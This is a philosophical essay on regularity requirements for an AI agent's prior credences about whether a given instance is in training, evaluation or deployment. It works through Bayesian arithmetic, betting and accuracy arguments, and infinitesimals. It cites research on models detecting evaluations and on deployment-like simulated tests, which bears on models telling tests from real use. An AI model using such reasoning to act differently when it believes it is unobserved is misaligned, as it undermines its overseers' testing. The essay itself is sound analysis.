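# Regularity requirements on an AI agent's prior credences about its own situation

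## What the requirement says: locations, evidence and zero priors

A regularity requirement is a rule about the probabilities an agent starts with. Its strongest form forbids assigning probability zero to anything that might be true. Weaker forms forbid this only for things the agent might come to observe. Philosophers developed the rule for ideal reasoners in general, usually with examples about coins and darts. It applies more specifically to AI agents because a language model often has to act without knowing what the action is for. It can receive the same request during training, during a safety test, or from a customer who is relying on the answer. If the model initially assigns probability zero to one of those situations, ordinary evidence cannot raise that probability.

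Researchers already test how well models judge their own situation. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cognitive abilities, includes 1,200 questions on "contextual self-location". One item shows the model a request for keywords from a research abstract and offers four answers: evaluation, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or deployment. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model reads transcripts from a collection of 746 and classifies each as evaluation or deployment. Nothing in a request for keywords settles where it came from, so an agent can at most spread its confidence over the possibilities, which requires prior probabilities.

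### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 to 1. An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it takes a given piece of evidence into account. Priors are relative to the evidence, so Tuesday's updated credences are the prior for Wednesday's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two core norms: credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a list of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to 1, and they should change by conditionalization.

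The credences at issue concern the agent's location, which is whether an instance of the agent (one running copy, handling one input) is in training, evaluation or deployment. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating because they are about which instance, time or place one occupies, rather than what the world as a whole is like. An agent could know exactly how many training runs, tests and customer sessions its developer will conduct this year and still have no idea which of them it is in.

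Evidence comes as an evidence partition, a list of mutually exclusive observations, exactly one of which the agent will make. Each member of the list is a cell. Conditionalization replaces every credence with the prior credence conditional on the cell the agent observes. In practice the agent strikes out whatever the observation rules out, then scales up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1. For a location L and a cell e, the ratio formula gives the result:

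P(L | e) = P(L and e) / P(e), provided that P(e) is not 0.

The numerator is the prior credence in the location multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of observing e given that location. The denominator is the sum of these products over all locations.

### Locations overlap in practice

This arithmetic works only if the locations exclude one another, but they overlap in the way developers run their models. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on its customers' sessions. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and ships the new version, as often as every five hours. The transcript of a deployed instance that edits somebody's code in the morning may therefore be training data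 by the afternoon.

At Anthropic, the overlap between training and deployment depends on the user. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on consumer plans choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions, and did not apply to business and API customers. The choice was still in place in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Two instances of Claude with identical prompts may therefore differ in whether their outputs are ever used for training. Evaluation also overlaps with deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues run automated graders on a model's simulated conversations before release and run the same graders on live traffic afterwards.

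One remedy is a longer list of locations, with separate entries for customer sessions that are used for training and those that are not. Li and colleagues already split training in two. The example below sorts instances more crudely, by the main purpose for which someone runs them, so an instance is in deployment if a real user wants the output, whatever happens to the transcript later. Anyone who specifies a prior has to choose some such rule first, because a credence of 0.1 in "deployment" means little until it is clear whether a monitored customer session counts.

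### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent's prior is 0.6 for training, 0.3 for evaluation and 0.1 for deployment. It will see one of three inputs: a prompt with no clue to its origin (e1), a prompt with visible grading text, such as a scoring rubric (e2), or a live customer record (e3).

| Location | Prior | Likelihood of e1 | Likelihood of e2 | Likelihood of e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
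| Training | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Deployment | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The likelihoods in each row sum to 1 because the agent receives exactly one of the inputs wherever it is. The rows differ because some inputs are more common in some places than in others. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a real example of this difference. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that deployed models probably do not yet perform, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect an evaluation.

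Multiplying each prior by its likelihoods gives the probability of every combination of location and cell:

| Location | With e1 | With e2 | With e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Deployment | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

To update, the agent divides each entry in the column for what it saw by that column's total. After a plain prompt, its credence in deployment is 0.09 / 0.78, or about 0.115. This is close to the prior of 0.1 because plain prompts are common in every location. After grading text, its credence in deployment is 0 / 0.21 = 0, and the rest is split between training (about 0.57) and evaluation (about 0.43). After a customer record, its credence in deployment is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.

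Now suppose the designer decides that deployment is too rare to include, sets its prior to zero and rescales the others, which gives 2/3 for training and 1/3 for evaluation. Plain prompts now have probability 0.767 and grading text 0.233. The probability of a customer record is (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 0) + (0 × 0.1) = 0. Nothing seems wrong with this agent until a customer record arrives, when the ratio formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

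That expression has no value. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, writes the relation between the quantities as a product: P(L | e) × P(e) = P(L and e). If P(e) and P(L and e) are both zero, every value of P(L | e) from 0 to 1 satisfies the equation, so the prior doesn't determine what the agent should believe about its location after seeing e. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, describes the standard rules as "hamstrung for zero probability events". Rules that do give an answer need more than the unconditional prior. The customer record makes the update fail, but with a prior of 0.1, or of one in a million, it would have made the agent certain that it was in deployment.

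### Full, restricted and joint regularity

Full regularity requires that every proposition that is possible, in a stated sense, gets positive probability. Philosophers have meant different things by "possible". According to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Abner Shimony meant logical possibility, David Lewis apparently meant metaphysical possibility, and Robert Stalnaker meant epistemic possibility, which covers whatever the agent's knowledge leaves open. Another candidate is doxastic possibility, which depends on what the agent believes. Tang points out that if "possible" means compatible with everything to which the agent gives credence 1, no agent can violate the requirement. For example, an agent with a zero prior for deployment is certain that it is not in deployment, so deployment is not possible for that agent and the zero is allowed. To rule out any priors, the requirement needs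 a sense of "possible" that does not depend on the agent's own credences.

The requirement must also apply to priors and not to every later credence. The agent that saw grading text correctly followed the ratio formula and ended with credence 0 that it was in deployment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this as an objection to regularity, since conditionalizing on a proposition always leaves its negation at zero.

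Restricted regularity is much weaker. It requires only that every cell of a stated finite evidence partition have positive probability, which guarantees that the agent's next update has a defined result. The worked example meets this requirement because the values in the bottom row of the second table, 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, are all positive.

Joint regularity requires a prior to give positive probability to every combination of a location and a cell, unless that combination is excluded a priori. A combination is excluded a priori when there are stated grounds for saying that it cannot occur, and those grounds are fixed before the evidence arrives and independent of the agent's credences. The example excludes three combinations (customer records in training, customer records in evaluation, and grading text in deployment), and its prior gives positive probability to each of the other six. A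 prior that meets this requirement also gives positive probability to every location that can produce at least one cell, and to every cell that at least one location can produce.

"Restricted regularity" and "joint regularity" are working names, because there are no settled ones. No single work seems to state the whole requirement, and its parts belong to separate literatures. Formal epistemologists argue over positive priors, other philosophers and statisticians argue over priors that consist of a set of probability functions, and another literature covers self-locating belief. Game theorists study how to act when one cannot tell one's situations apart. For instance, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, build test problems around an agent that cannot distinguish a simulation from the real world and does not remember whether it has been in a simulation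 before. Machine learning researchers build the benchmarks that measure how language models interpret their surroundings.

The closest thing to the distinction between restricted and joint regularity is in a short post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity* (2021). Pruss separates propositions that could be somebody's evidence, such as that a multimeter seems to show 3.1 volts, from hypotheses such as relativity theory, which no human being could observe. He points out that the problem of dividing by zero affects only the propositions one might conditionalize on, so it gives no direct reason for a positive prior on relativity theory. Locations are like relativity theory in this respect, because the agent never observes deployment as such but draws a conclusion about its location from something it does observe, such as a customer record.

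### What positive cells leave unprotected

In the worked example, a zero prior for deployment caused a visible failure only because no other location could produce a customer record. Real evaluations can now produce evidence that resembles deployment. Williams and colleagues take de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment and have the new model write the next reply. They showed the transcripts to fresh instances of GPT-5.2, the model that had produced them, and asked which came from evaluations. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated transcripts and 5.38% of the genuine ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test they tried. For coding agents, they also simulated the results of tool calls, using the original code and read-only network access. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones then chose the simulated session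 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

Suppose evaluation produces a customer record one time in ten, with likelihoods of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three cells, and the prior stays at 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The cells now have probabilities of about 0.767, 0.2 and 0.033. All are positive, so restricted regularity holds and every update is defined. After a customer record, the agent's credence in deployment is (0 × 0.1) / 0.033 = 0, and its credence in evaluation is 1. An agent with the original prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have a credence in deployment of 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 after the same record.

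More evidence widens the gap. Suppose the next message is ten times as likely from a real customer as from a test. The agent at 0.25 moves to about 0.77, while the agent at zero stays at zero. It will stay there forever if it updates only by conditionalizing on evidence with positive probability. Easwaran explains that the probability of a hypothesis together with some evidence can never exceed the probability of the hypothesis alone, so a numerator that starts at zero remains zero. In one way this is worse than the undefined update. A division by zero may stop the program and alert an engineer, but this agent keeps producing well-formed credences while treating every customer as a test.

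Adding a positive prior for each location does not completely solve the problem. The prior in the first table (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) gives every cell and every location a positive probability. But if evaluators do in fact replay customer records while the agent still gives that combination a likelihood of zero, the agent becomes certain that it is in deployment when it sees a replayed record. Tang notes that under the ratio formula a credence of 1 stays at 1 through all later conditionalization. Joint regularity rules this prior out, because the combination of evaluation and a customer record can occur but has probability zero.

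Much therefore depends on which combinations the designer excludes, and current practice casts doubt on all three exclusions in the example. Cursor trains on live customer sessions. OpenAI runs evaluations on conversations that real users started. Grading text may also appear in deployment. Williams and colleagues report anecdotally that the real conversations their detector mistook for evaluations were mostly from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, and a student may well paste in the marking scheme. The zeros simplify the arithmetic, but a designer who used them in a working agent would have to justify each one.

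## The arguments for positive priors, and how far they reach

Philosophers have argued on several grounds that it is irrational to leave a zero in a prior, even if the designer has a sensible reason for it, such as that deployment is rare or that the zero simplifies the calculations. Most of their arguments are for full regularity, which is much more than a designer needs, and most of them fail to establish it. They are stronger when the propositions at stake concern three locations and a short list of inputs.

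### Open-mindedness

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), gave two reasons for regularity. One was that it should make sense to conditionalize on anything that could be true, which rules out the undefined update in the worked example. The other was that someone with a zero prior "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms made the same complaint in the same year. Easwaran reconstructs it roughly as follows:

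1. An agent changes its credences only by conditionalization.
2. Conditional credences come from the ratio formula.
3. So an agent with credence 0 in a proposition will never be confident of it, whatever it learns.
4. For any proposition that might be true, some evidence would make a reasonable agent confident of it.
5. So a reasonable agent does not give credence 0 to a proposition that might be true.

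Step 3 is the arithmetic that kept the credence in deployment at zero even after the agent saw a customer record, and it also keeps a credence of 1 from changing.

Easwaran rejects step 2. Karl Popper and others treated conditional credence as a basic quantity, which can have a value even when P(E) = 0. On their accounts, an agent can become confident of a zero-credence hypothesis by learning something else that had credence 0. A defender of regularity might reply that nobody ever observes anything that had credence 0. Easwaran answers that, if so, it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving such things.

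This works for Easwaran's examples, such as a dart that lands exactly on a line with no width, but it doesn't help an agent with a zero prior for deployment. If tests can contain customer records, seeing a record has positive probability. Popper's account then gives the same result as the ratio formula, and the probability of deployment stays at zero. The agent would be disregarding messages that are much more likely to come from a customer than from a test, which is exactly the stubbornness Lewis had in mind.

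Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects instead that regularity is a poor model of open-mindedness for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can't track every coherent hypothesis, so it has to reason with a small model of its situation. A poker player, for example, considers the standard cards an opponent might hold, but not a nonstandard card such as the "earl of quills". According to Greco, leaving a possibility out amounts to giving it probability zero, because the probabilities of the possibilities in the model already sum to 1. Adding "none of the above" at 1% doesn't help much, since nobody can say how likely any particular evidence would be if it were true. Greco therefore takes open-mindedness to be a readiness to replace the model.

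That is a good reason to give up on full regularity, and it applies to lists of locations too. A designer who lists training, evaluation and deployment may have forgotten that engineers sometimes replay an old session to find a bug. But it doesn't justify assigning zero to a location already on the list, since using a positive number there takes almost no computation.

### A bet that can lose and cannot win

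A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who considers each of them fair. Anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is open to one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny (both in 1955), and later Rudolf Carnap, wanted a stronger condition called strict coherence. It also rules out credences that would lead someone to consider each bet in a set fair when the set can lose money and cannot make any.

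Suppose an agent has credence 1 that it is in a test, and somebody offers it the following bet for a stake of y pounds.

| Choice | It is in a test | It is not in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | 0 | −y |
| Refuse the bet | 0 | 0 |

By the agent's own credences, accepting has an expected value of (1 × 0) + (0 × −y) = 0, however large y is. The argument for regularity is then:

1. A rational agent considers a bet fair if its expected value is zero.
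2. A rational agent never considers a bet fair if it might lose and cannot win.
3. Credence 1 in something that might be false gives a bet of this kind an expected value of zero.
4. So a rational agent does not have credence 1 in anything that might be false.

The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) shows that an agent can fall into this trap without stating a credence of 0. To adapt its example, suppose an agent gives credence 0.4 to both "I am not in training" and "I am in evaluation", and has no stated view about deployment. It will sell, for £4, a bet that pays £10 if it is not in training, and buy, for £4, a bet that pays £10 if it is in evaluation. In training neither bet pays, and in evaluation the two payouts cancel, so it breaks even in both cases. In deployment it pays out £10 and receives nothing. The two equal credences imply a credence of 0 in deployment,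 so anyone checking a prior for zeros has to compare the stated credences with each other as well as read each one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, so the trouble with its credences can't be that they will cost it money. Defenders of Dutch book arguments usually say that the bets expose a kind of inconsistency. That is easier to believe when the bets guarantee a loss than when they only make one possible.

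Easwaran disputes premise 1. An agent should accept a bet at a better than fair price, but at exactly the fair price something other than expected value can break the tie, such as the fact that the bet can lose and cannot win. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works with this weaker premise, because someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation will pay 59p for a £1 bet on each, and is sure to lose 18p. The argument for regularity no longer works. Paying the agent that is certain it is in a test a penny to take the bet in the table makes the bet better than fair, but the agent then wins a penny whenever it is right, so the bet can now win.

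I think a neutral reader should grant that Easwaran has blocked the proof.

But the agent would still risk any sum to win a penny on a bet that it is in a test, and a designer may care more about this than about whether the agent counts as irrational.

### Certainty without evidence

Tang describes another common argument for regularity, that credence should match the strength of one's evidence. Credence 1 then requires incontrovertible evidence. Nobody has incontrovertible evidence for something that might be false, so nobody should have credence 1 in it. David Christensen, whom Greco quotes, gives the example of a person who has never made a mistake in balancing a checkbook. Even that person isn't entitled to be certain, because a mistake is still possible.

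The weak point is the claim that evidence for a proposition that could have been false is never incontrovertible. Tang notes that while someone is having an experience of blackness, it is arguably rational for them to be certain of this, although they might not have had the experience. An omniscient being could be certain of many things that might have been otherwise.

A related argument holds that if an impossible proposition gets credence 0, a possible one should get more. Easwaran replies that the number only partly describes an agent's opinions. Two propositions can both have credence 0 while the agent's conditional credences, or its list of open possibilities, distinguish the possible one from the impossible one. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) presents a counterexample to Easwaran's proposals and to similar ones by Bruno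 de Finetti and Alan Hájek. These proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, as intended, but get other comparisons wrong.

None of this does much to justify a zero prior for deployment. Credence 0 in deployment is credence 1 in "training or evaluation", and an agent that has read nothing yet has no evidence that could support such certainty. A designer might have another kind of reason to exclude deployment a priori, for instance that this copy runs only on a sealed test machine with no connection to any user. The rarity of deployment is a reason only for a low prior, and the evidential argument doesn't determine how low.

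### Accuracy

Credences can also be more or less accurate. A scoring rule measures this with a penalty that depends on the agent's credences and on what turns out to be true. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −ln P(T), where T is the true location. The Brier rule adds up the squared differences between the agent's credences and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the true location and 0 for the others. The table compares the original prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the prior of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

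| True location | Logarithmic, deployment at 0.1 | Logarithmic, deployment at 0 | Brier, deployment at 0.1 | Brier, deployment at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Evaluation | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Deployment | 2.30 | Infinite | 1.26 | 1.56 |

The argument assumes that the logarithmic rule is the right measure of inaccuracy and that a rational agent does not risk infinite inaccuracy in a situation that might be its own. Under this rule, credence 0 in the true situation is infinitely inaccurate, so a rational agent gives positive credence to every situation that might be its own.

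The argument fails under the Brier rule, because the penalty can never exceed 2. A designer whose own credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would expect an average penalty of 0.540 from an agent that shares them and 0.556 from the agent with the zero. A designer might accept that small difference in exchange for a simpler prior. Under the logarithmic rule, the same designer would expect an infinite penalty from the agent with the zero.

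So the case depends on which rule is right. Both are proper, which means that an agent always expects the lowest penalty from the credences it has. With three or more options, the logarithmic rule is, up to a constant multiple, the only proper rule whose penalty depends solely on the credence in the true option. Whether accuracy should depend on that alone is disputed. Language models are trained with a logarithmic loss, but that loss scores their predictions of the next piece of text, and a model can predict text well without having sensible credences about its location.

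Even the logarithmic rule gives the agent no reason to raise its zero credence in deployment. The agent calculates its expected penalty by multiplying the infinite penalty by its probability of deployment, which is zero, and by the usual convention the product is zero. Only someone who gives deployment a positive probability expects the agent's zero credence to incur a penalty.

### Which possibilities count

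All these arguments concern propositions that "might" be true, and what regularity demands depends on what "might" means. In the lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek shows that narrow logical possibility is a poor reading. No law of logic rules out that Clinton is the number 17, so on that reading a regular agent would have to give this proposition some credence.

Metaphysical possibility is too strict a standard in some cases and too lax in others. It is metaphysically possible that no thinking thing exists, but Hájek finds it odd to require a thinker to take that seriously. If water is necessarily H2O, the standard lets an agent be certain of it from the start, although chemists had to discover it. The same problem could arise with an agent's own location. Many philosophers hold that a person could not have had different parents. Someone might similarly argue that a running copy of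 a model could not have belonged to a different session, so a copy in a test could not have been deployed. Metaphysical regularity would then permit that copy to assign deployment a prior of zero, even though it does not know which session it is in.

If regularity requires positive credence only in epistemic possibilities, an agent may be certain of whatever it knows. Tang objects that we may know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE without having the kind of evidence that warrants certainty. Requiring positive credence only in doxastic possibilities is even laxer, since an agent that merely believes it is in a test could then give zero credence to not being in one.

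Tang's own version uses a priori possibility, which covers whatever reasoning alone cannot rule out. It allows an agent to have credence 1 in p only if p is true in every a priori possible case in which the agent has credence 1 in p.

Tang's rule may allow an agent to be certain that it exists, since if having a credence requires existing, no agent can be certain that it exists and be wrong. The rule forbids credence 1 in "I am deployed", because a copy in a test with a realistic customer record could be certain that it was deployed. It also forbids credence 0, because a deployed copy could have started with a zero prior for deployment. Both prohibitions apply whatever the agent knows or believes.

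The rule also repairs the betting argument. Shimony assumed that if p could be false, an agent certain of p could lose a bet on it. Tang points out that the agent can lose only if there is a possible case in which p is false and the agent is both certain of p and betting on it. There is no such case for "I exist", because an agent that doesn't exist places no bets. Strict coherence thus supports Tang's version of regularity but not Shimony's. The two versions agree about "I am not deployed", since a deployed agent can place the bet and lose it.

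### Hájek's objections

Hájek would like regularity to be true. One reason he gives for caring about it is that various results about how Bayesian opinions converge depend on it. But he argues that it fails even when "possible" means only what the agent treats as a live possibility.

One objection concerns infinite spaces. A dart thrown at random at a line must land on some point, but with ordinary real numbers every point has probability zero. Defenders reply with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number. Hájek answers that even with infinitesimals, regularity fails if the set of possibilities is large enough. Pruss (2021) argues more modestly, in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, that a well-chosen ordinary probability measure can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases scientists actually meet. The problem doesn't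 arise for a finite list, such as three locations and three inputs.

Hájek's next objection is that a rational agent may lack any credence, even zero, in some live possibilities. Several philosophers hold that people deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own choices. Hájek admits this is controversial, but he needs only the claim that such gaps are permissible. If they are, they affect a designer whose evidence partition includes the agent's own future actions. They don't excuse a gap about the agent's location, because the agent isn't choosing whether it is in a test.

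Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. As Greco summarizes it, some coherent hypotheses involve gambles with infinite expected value, and any positive credence in them makes the value of every option infinite or undefined. Full regularity requires positive credence in all of these hypotheses, but a requirement that covers only a short list of locations with finite stakes does not.

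### Zeros that learning creates

Conditionalizing gives credence zero to any possibility the evidence rules out, and even a defender of full regularity has to allow those zeros. Lewis therefore required regularity only of initial credences, and "initial" must mean before any of the evidence in question. For an agent that starts each conversation afresh, a natural point to apply the requirement is before the first message.

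Greco doubts that the restriction is well motivated. An agent can foresee from the start that it may become certain of something false. Suppose it mistakes a student's marking scheme for a grader's rubric and conditionalizes on being graded. Further conditionalizing can't correct this mistake, just as it can't help an agent whose prior gave the truth zero credence.

A designer can reduce the risk by describing the evidence cautiously, as "text that looks like a rubric". Another remedy is to drop the assumption that agents become certain of what they observe, which the essay *Radical Probabilism* calls "dogmatism of perception". Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating does this. The agent shifts its credences over the cells without taking any of them to 1, then averages its old conditional credences using the new weights:

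P_new(L) = sum over all cells e of P_old(L | e) × P_new(e)

In the worked example, the agent's credence in deployment is 0 after grading text and about 0.115 after a plain prompt. If the agent is 98% sure that it saw grading text and 2% sure that it saw a plain prompt, its new credence in deployment is (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 0.115), or about 0.002. Later evidence can raise that number. But Jeffrey's rule still relies on the old conditional credences, and Easwaran points out that it is undefined when they are undefined. This happens if the agent shifts any weight to a cell with prior probability zero, because calculating the credences conditional on that cell requires dividing by zero.

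## Choosing the evidence that must get positive probability

A designer can prevent undefined updates by giving every cell positive probability, but someone first has to decide what the cells are. The worked example has three. Another designer might list thirty, or split customer records by country. If one prior could give positive probability to every cell in every finite list of this kind, nobody would have to choose.

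### One partition or all of them

Requiring a prior to give positive probability to every member of every finite partition of the evidence amounts to requiring full regularity over the evidence, so the restriction to finite partitions does not weaken the requirement. Let A be anything the agent might observe. Exactly one of "A" and "not A" will happen, so the two form a finite partition, and the prior must give A positive probability.

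A designer can cover a single stated partition of n cells by giving each cell a probability of 1/n. The designer can also cover an infinite series of finite partitions, as long as the partitions can be numbered. To do this, the designer numbers all their cells 1, 2, 3 and so on, picks one possible outcome from each, and gives the outcome from cell k a weight of 1/2^k, adding the weights if the same outcome is picked more than once. The weights sum to 1, and every cell contains an outcome with positive weight.

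Covering all finite partitions at once depends on how many outcomes there are. Suppose that the agent could observe the exact moment at which a message arrives, to infinitely many decimal places. Ordinary probabilities cannot be positive for all those moments:

1. Take any collection of mutually exclusive observations. Fewer than n of them can have a probability greater than 1/n, because n of them would total more than 1.
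2. Every positive real number is greater than 1/n for some whole number n.
3. So every observation with positive probability appears on the list of those above 1/2, or those above 1/3, or those above 1/4, and so on.
4. Each list is finite. Going through the lists in order therefore numbers all the observations with positive probability, which means that they are countable.

A single second contains uncountably many moments, so any real-valued prior assigns probability zero to all but countably many of them. This holds however the prior weights the moments, whether equally or not.

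### Transcripts can be numbered

An AI agent never receives an exact moment, though. Its clock gives the time in whole milliseconds or microseconds, and it receives images as finite grids of numbers and text as strings of tokens, which are words and word fragments. One can number all finite transcripts by listing them from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order.

A prior that covers them is also easy to write down. Suppose a transcript counts as complete only when it ends, so that no transcript is also the beginning of another. The prior can then give all the transcripts of length k a combined probability of 1/2^k, divided equally among them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular two-token transcript gets 1/4 × 1/10^10, or 2.5 × 10^-11. Any cell defined in terms of transcripts contains at least one of them, so its probability is positive too, and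 this one prior therefore covers every finite partition of this kind of evidence.

The agent can't give infinitely many transcripts the same positive probability, because finitely many of them would already total more than 1. Some philosophers would replace numerical probabilities with judgements of the form "this is at least as probable as that". DiBella, in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022), defends a version of regularity for such judgements, on which nobody should be at least as confident in something impossible as in something possible.

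Even then, equal treatment creates a conflict between regularity and a principle called monotone continuity. Suppose a fair lottery has infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The even-numbered tickets together are at least as probable as the first ten tickets, or the first million, since they include that many equally probable tickets. Monotone continuity would extend this comparison to the limit, making the even tickets at least as probable as all the tickets together. The odd tickets would then add nothing, so a win for an odd ticket would be no more probable than an impossibility, which violates regularity. DiBella proves that the two principles conflict in every fair infinite lottery.

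A designer can avoid this problem simply by favouring shorter transcripts, as the prior above does, or by using the limit on how much text a model can take in. The limit makes the list finite, so a fair prior over it is possible, even though a limit of a million tokens still allows 10^5,000,000 full-length transcripts.

### Infinitesimals and the endless run of heads

An agent that ran forever would have an infinite transcript, and there are uncountably many possible infinite transcripts even with a vocabulary of two tokens. A designer can leave them out because no agent ever finishes reading one. Philosophers care about them because they want a rule for ideal reasoners, and their standard example is a fair coin tossed forever. The first n tosses all come up heads with probability 1/2^n. An endless run of heads is no more probable than that for any n, so its ordinary probability must be zero.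 The same is true of every other infinite sequence, even though one of the sequences must occur.

Skyrms and Lewis suggested in 1980 that credences could take hyperreal values. The hyperreals, which Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s, follow the same rules of arithmetic as the real numbers but include infinitesimals. The countability proof fails at its second step if credences can be infinitesimal, because a positive infinitesimal is not greater than 1/n for any ordinary whole number n. Bernstein and Wattenberg showed in 1969 how to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability. Howson, in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2016), points out that infinite sequences of heads and tails correspond to such points, so the construction should work for coins too.

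In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't save regularity. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times. Let H1 be the event that every toss comes up heads, and H2 the event that every toss after the first comes up heads.

1. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so P(H1) = 1/2 × P(H2).
2. H1 and H2 are events of the same kind, an endless run of heads, except that one starts a second later. So P(H1) = P(H2).
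3. It follows that P(H1) = 1/2 × P(H1), and the only solution is zero.

The argument works in either number system, so using infinitesimals does not avoid its conclusion. A defender of regularity has to reject step 2.

Howson does so by counting. H2 leaves the first toss open, so it contains two sequences, one starting with heads and one with tails, whereas H1 contains only one, so the two cannot have the same structure. But as Parker points out in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (2018), this is a difference between the sets that represent the events, and Williamson was comparing the physical events themselves. Parker also gives a reason for step 2. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and if those laws and the local circumstances fix an event's chance, then starting the event a second later cannot change its chance.

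Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2018), argue that the argument switches between a model that starts counting at the first toss and one that starts at the second. H2 in the later-starting model has the same probability as H1 in the earlier-starting one, but within either model the probabilities differ by a factor of two. Parker replies that step 2 was always a claim about similar events in a single model. Bottazzi and Katz, in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), treat even the endless numbering 1, 2, 3 as a modelling choice. One could instead represent a vast number of tosses by an infinite hyperreal whole number N, so that dropping the first toss leaves N − 1, which is fewer. That model is coherent, but it describes a different example, because Williamson's sequence has no last toss.

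These replies show that regular hyperreal models exist, but it is still odd that, in such a model, waiting a second doubles the probability of an endless run of heads. *Evaluating the Infinite*, a 2025 paper on infinite quantities, accepts the doubling, which seems the more candid response.

Williamson's opponents have a better argument against symmetry principles in general. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (2025), consider a particle that hits a random point on a sphere. A theorem from 1947 divides the sphere into four pieces, A, B, C and D, such that B is a rotated copy of B, C and D together, and C is a rotated copy of A, B and C together. If rotation never changes a probability, then P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D), so C and D have probability zero. By the same reasoning, A and B have probability zero, so the particle has zero probability of hitting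 the sphere, which contradicts the assumption that it hits it. This contradiction doesn't depend on regularity. Applying the symmetry principle only to well-behaved regions avoids it, and Goodsell and Nebel grant that Williamson's argument would survive this restriction. But they think a defender of regularity has much less reason to accept the restricted principle.

None of this affects finite transcripts, because step 2 is false for them. For example, five heads in a row have probability 1/32, while the last four of them have probability 1/16.

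### An infinitesimal prior for deployment

A designer might give deployment an infinitesimal prior d to represent it as possible but too rare to matter. This would fix one of the two failures in the worked example. If only deployment can produce a customer record, the agent's credence in deployment after seeing one is (d × 0.1) / (d × 0.1) = 1, whereas a zero prior gave 0 / 0.

The other failure remains because, as Easwaran points out, P(A | B) can never exceed P(A) / P(B). If P(A) is infinitesimal and P(B) is an ordinary positive number, P(A | B) is therefore infinitesimal too. Once tests can also contain customer records, the record has an ordinary probability of about 0.033, so the credence in deployment is still infinitesimal after the agent sees it. Any amount of further evidence with ordinary probability leaves that credence infinitesimal, so such evidence can't make the agent confident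 that it is deployed, just as it couldn't with a zero prior.

Easwaran also doubts that any physical agent could have hyperreal credences. An agent's beliefs depend on its physical state, which ordinary real numbers describe. The usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, do not prove that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists. It would be surprising if the link between physical states and beliefs were more complicated than anything those axioms can establish. So no physical fact settles which infinitesimal a given credence is. A defender can reject one of the premises, for example by holding that some physical quantities are themselves hyperreal, but that is a large physical assumption to make for the sake of an epistemological principle.

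Hájek's objection about very large spaces also stands. Mancosu and Massas prove in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* (2023) that a regular prior over all subsets of a space needs a number system strictly larger than the space.

### Fine cells and coarse cells

When the evidence is finite, the practical difficulty is deciding how finely to divide it. If a narrow category of evidence has positive probability, so does any broader category that contains it. For example, if "a customer record dated today" has positive probability, so does "a customer record", because an event is at least as probable as any of its parts. Mancosu and Massas show that this holds for very general kinds of probability value, including hyperreal ones.

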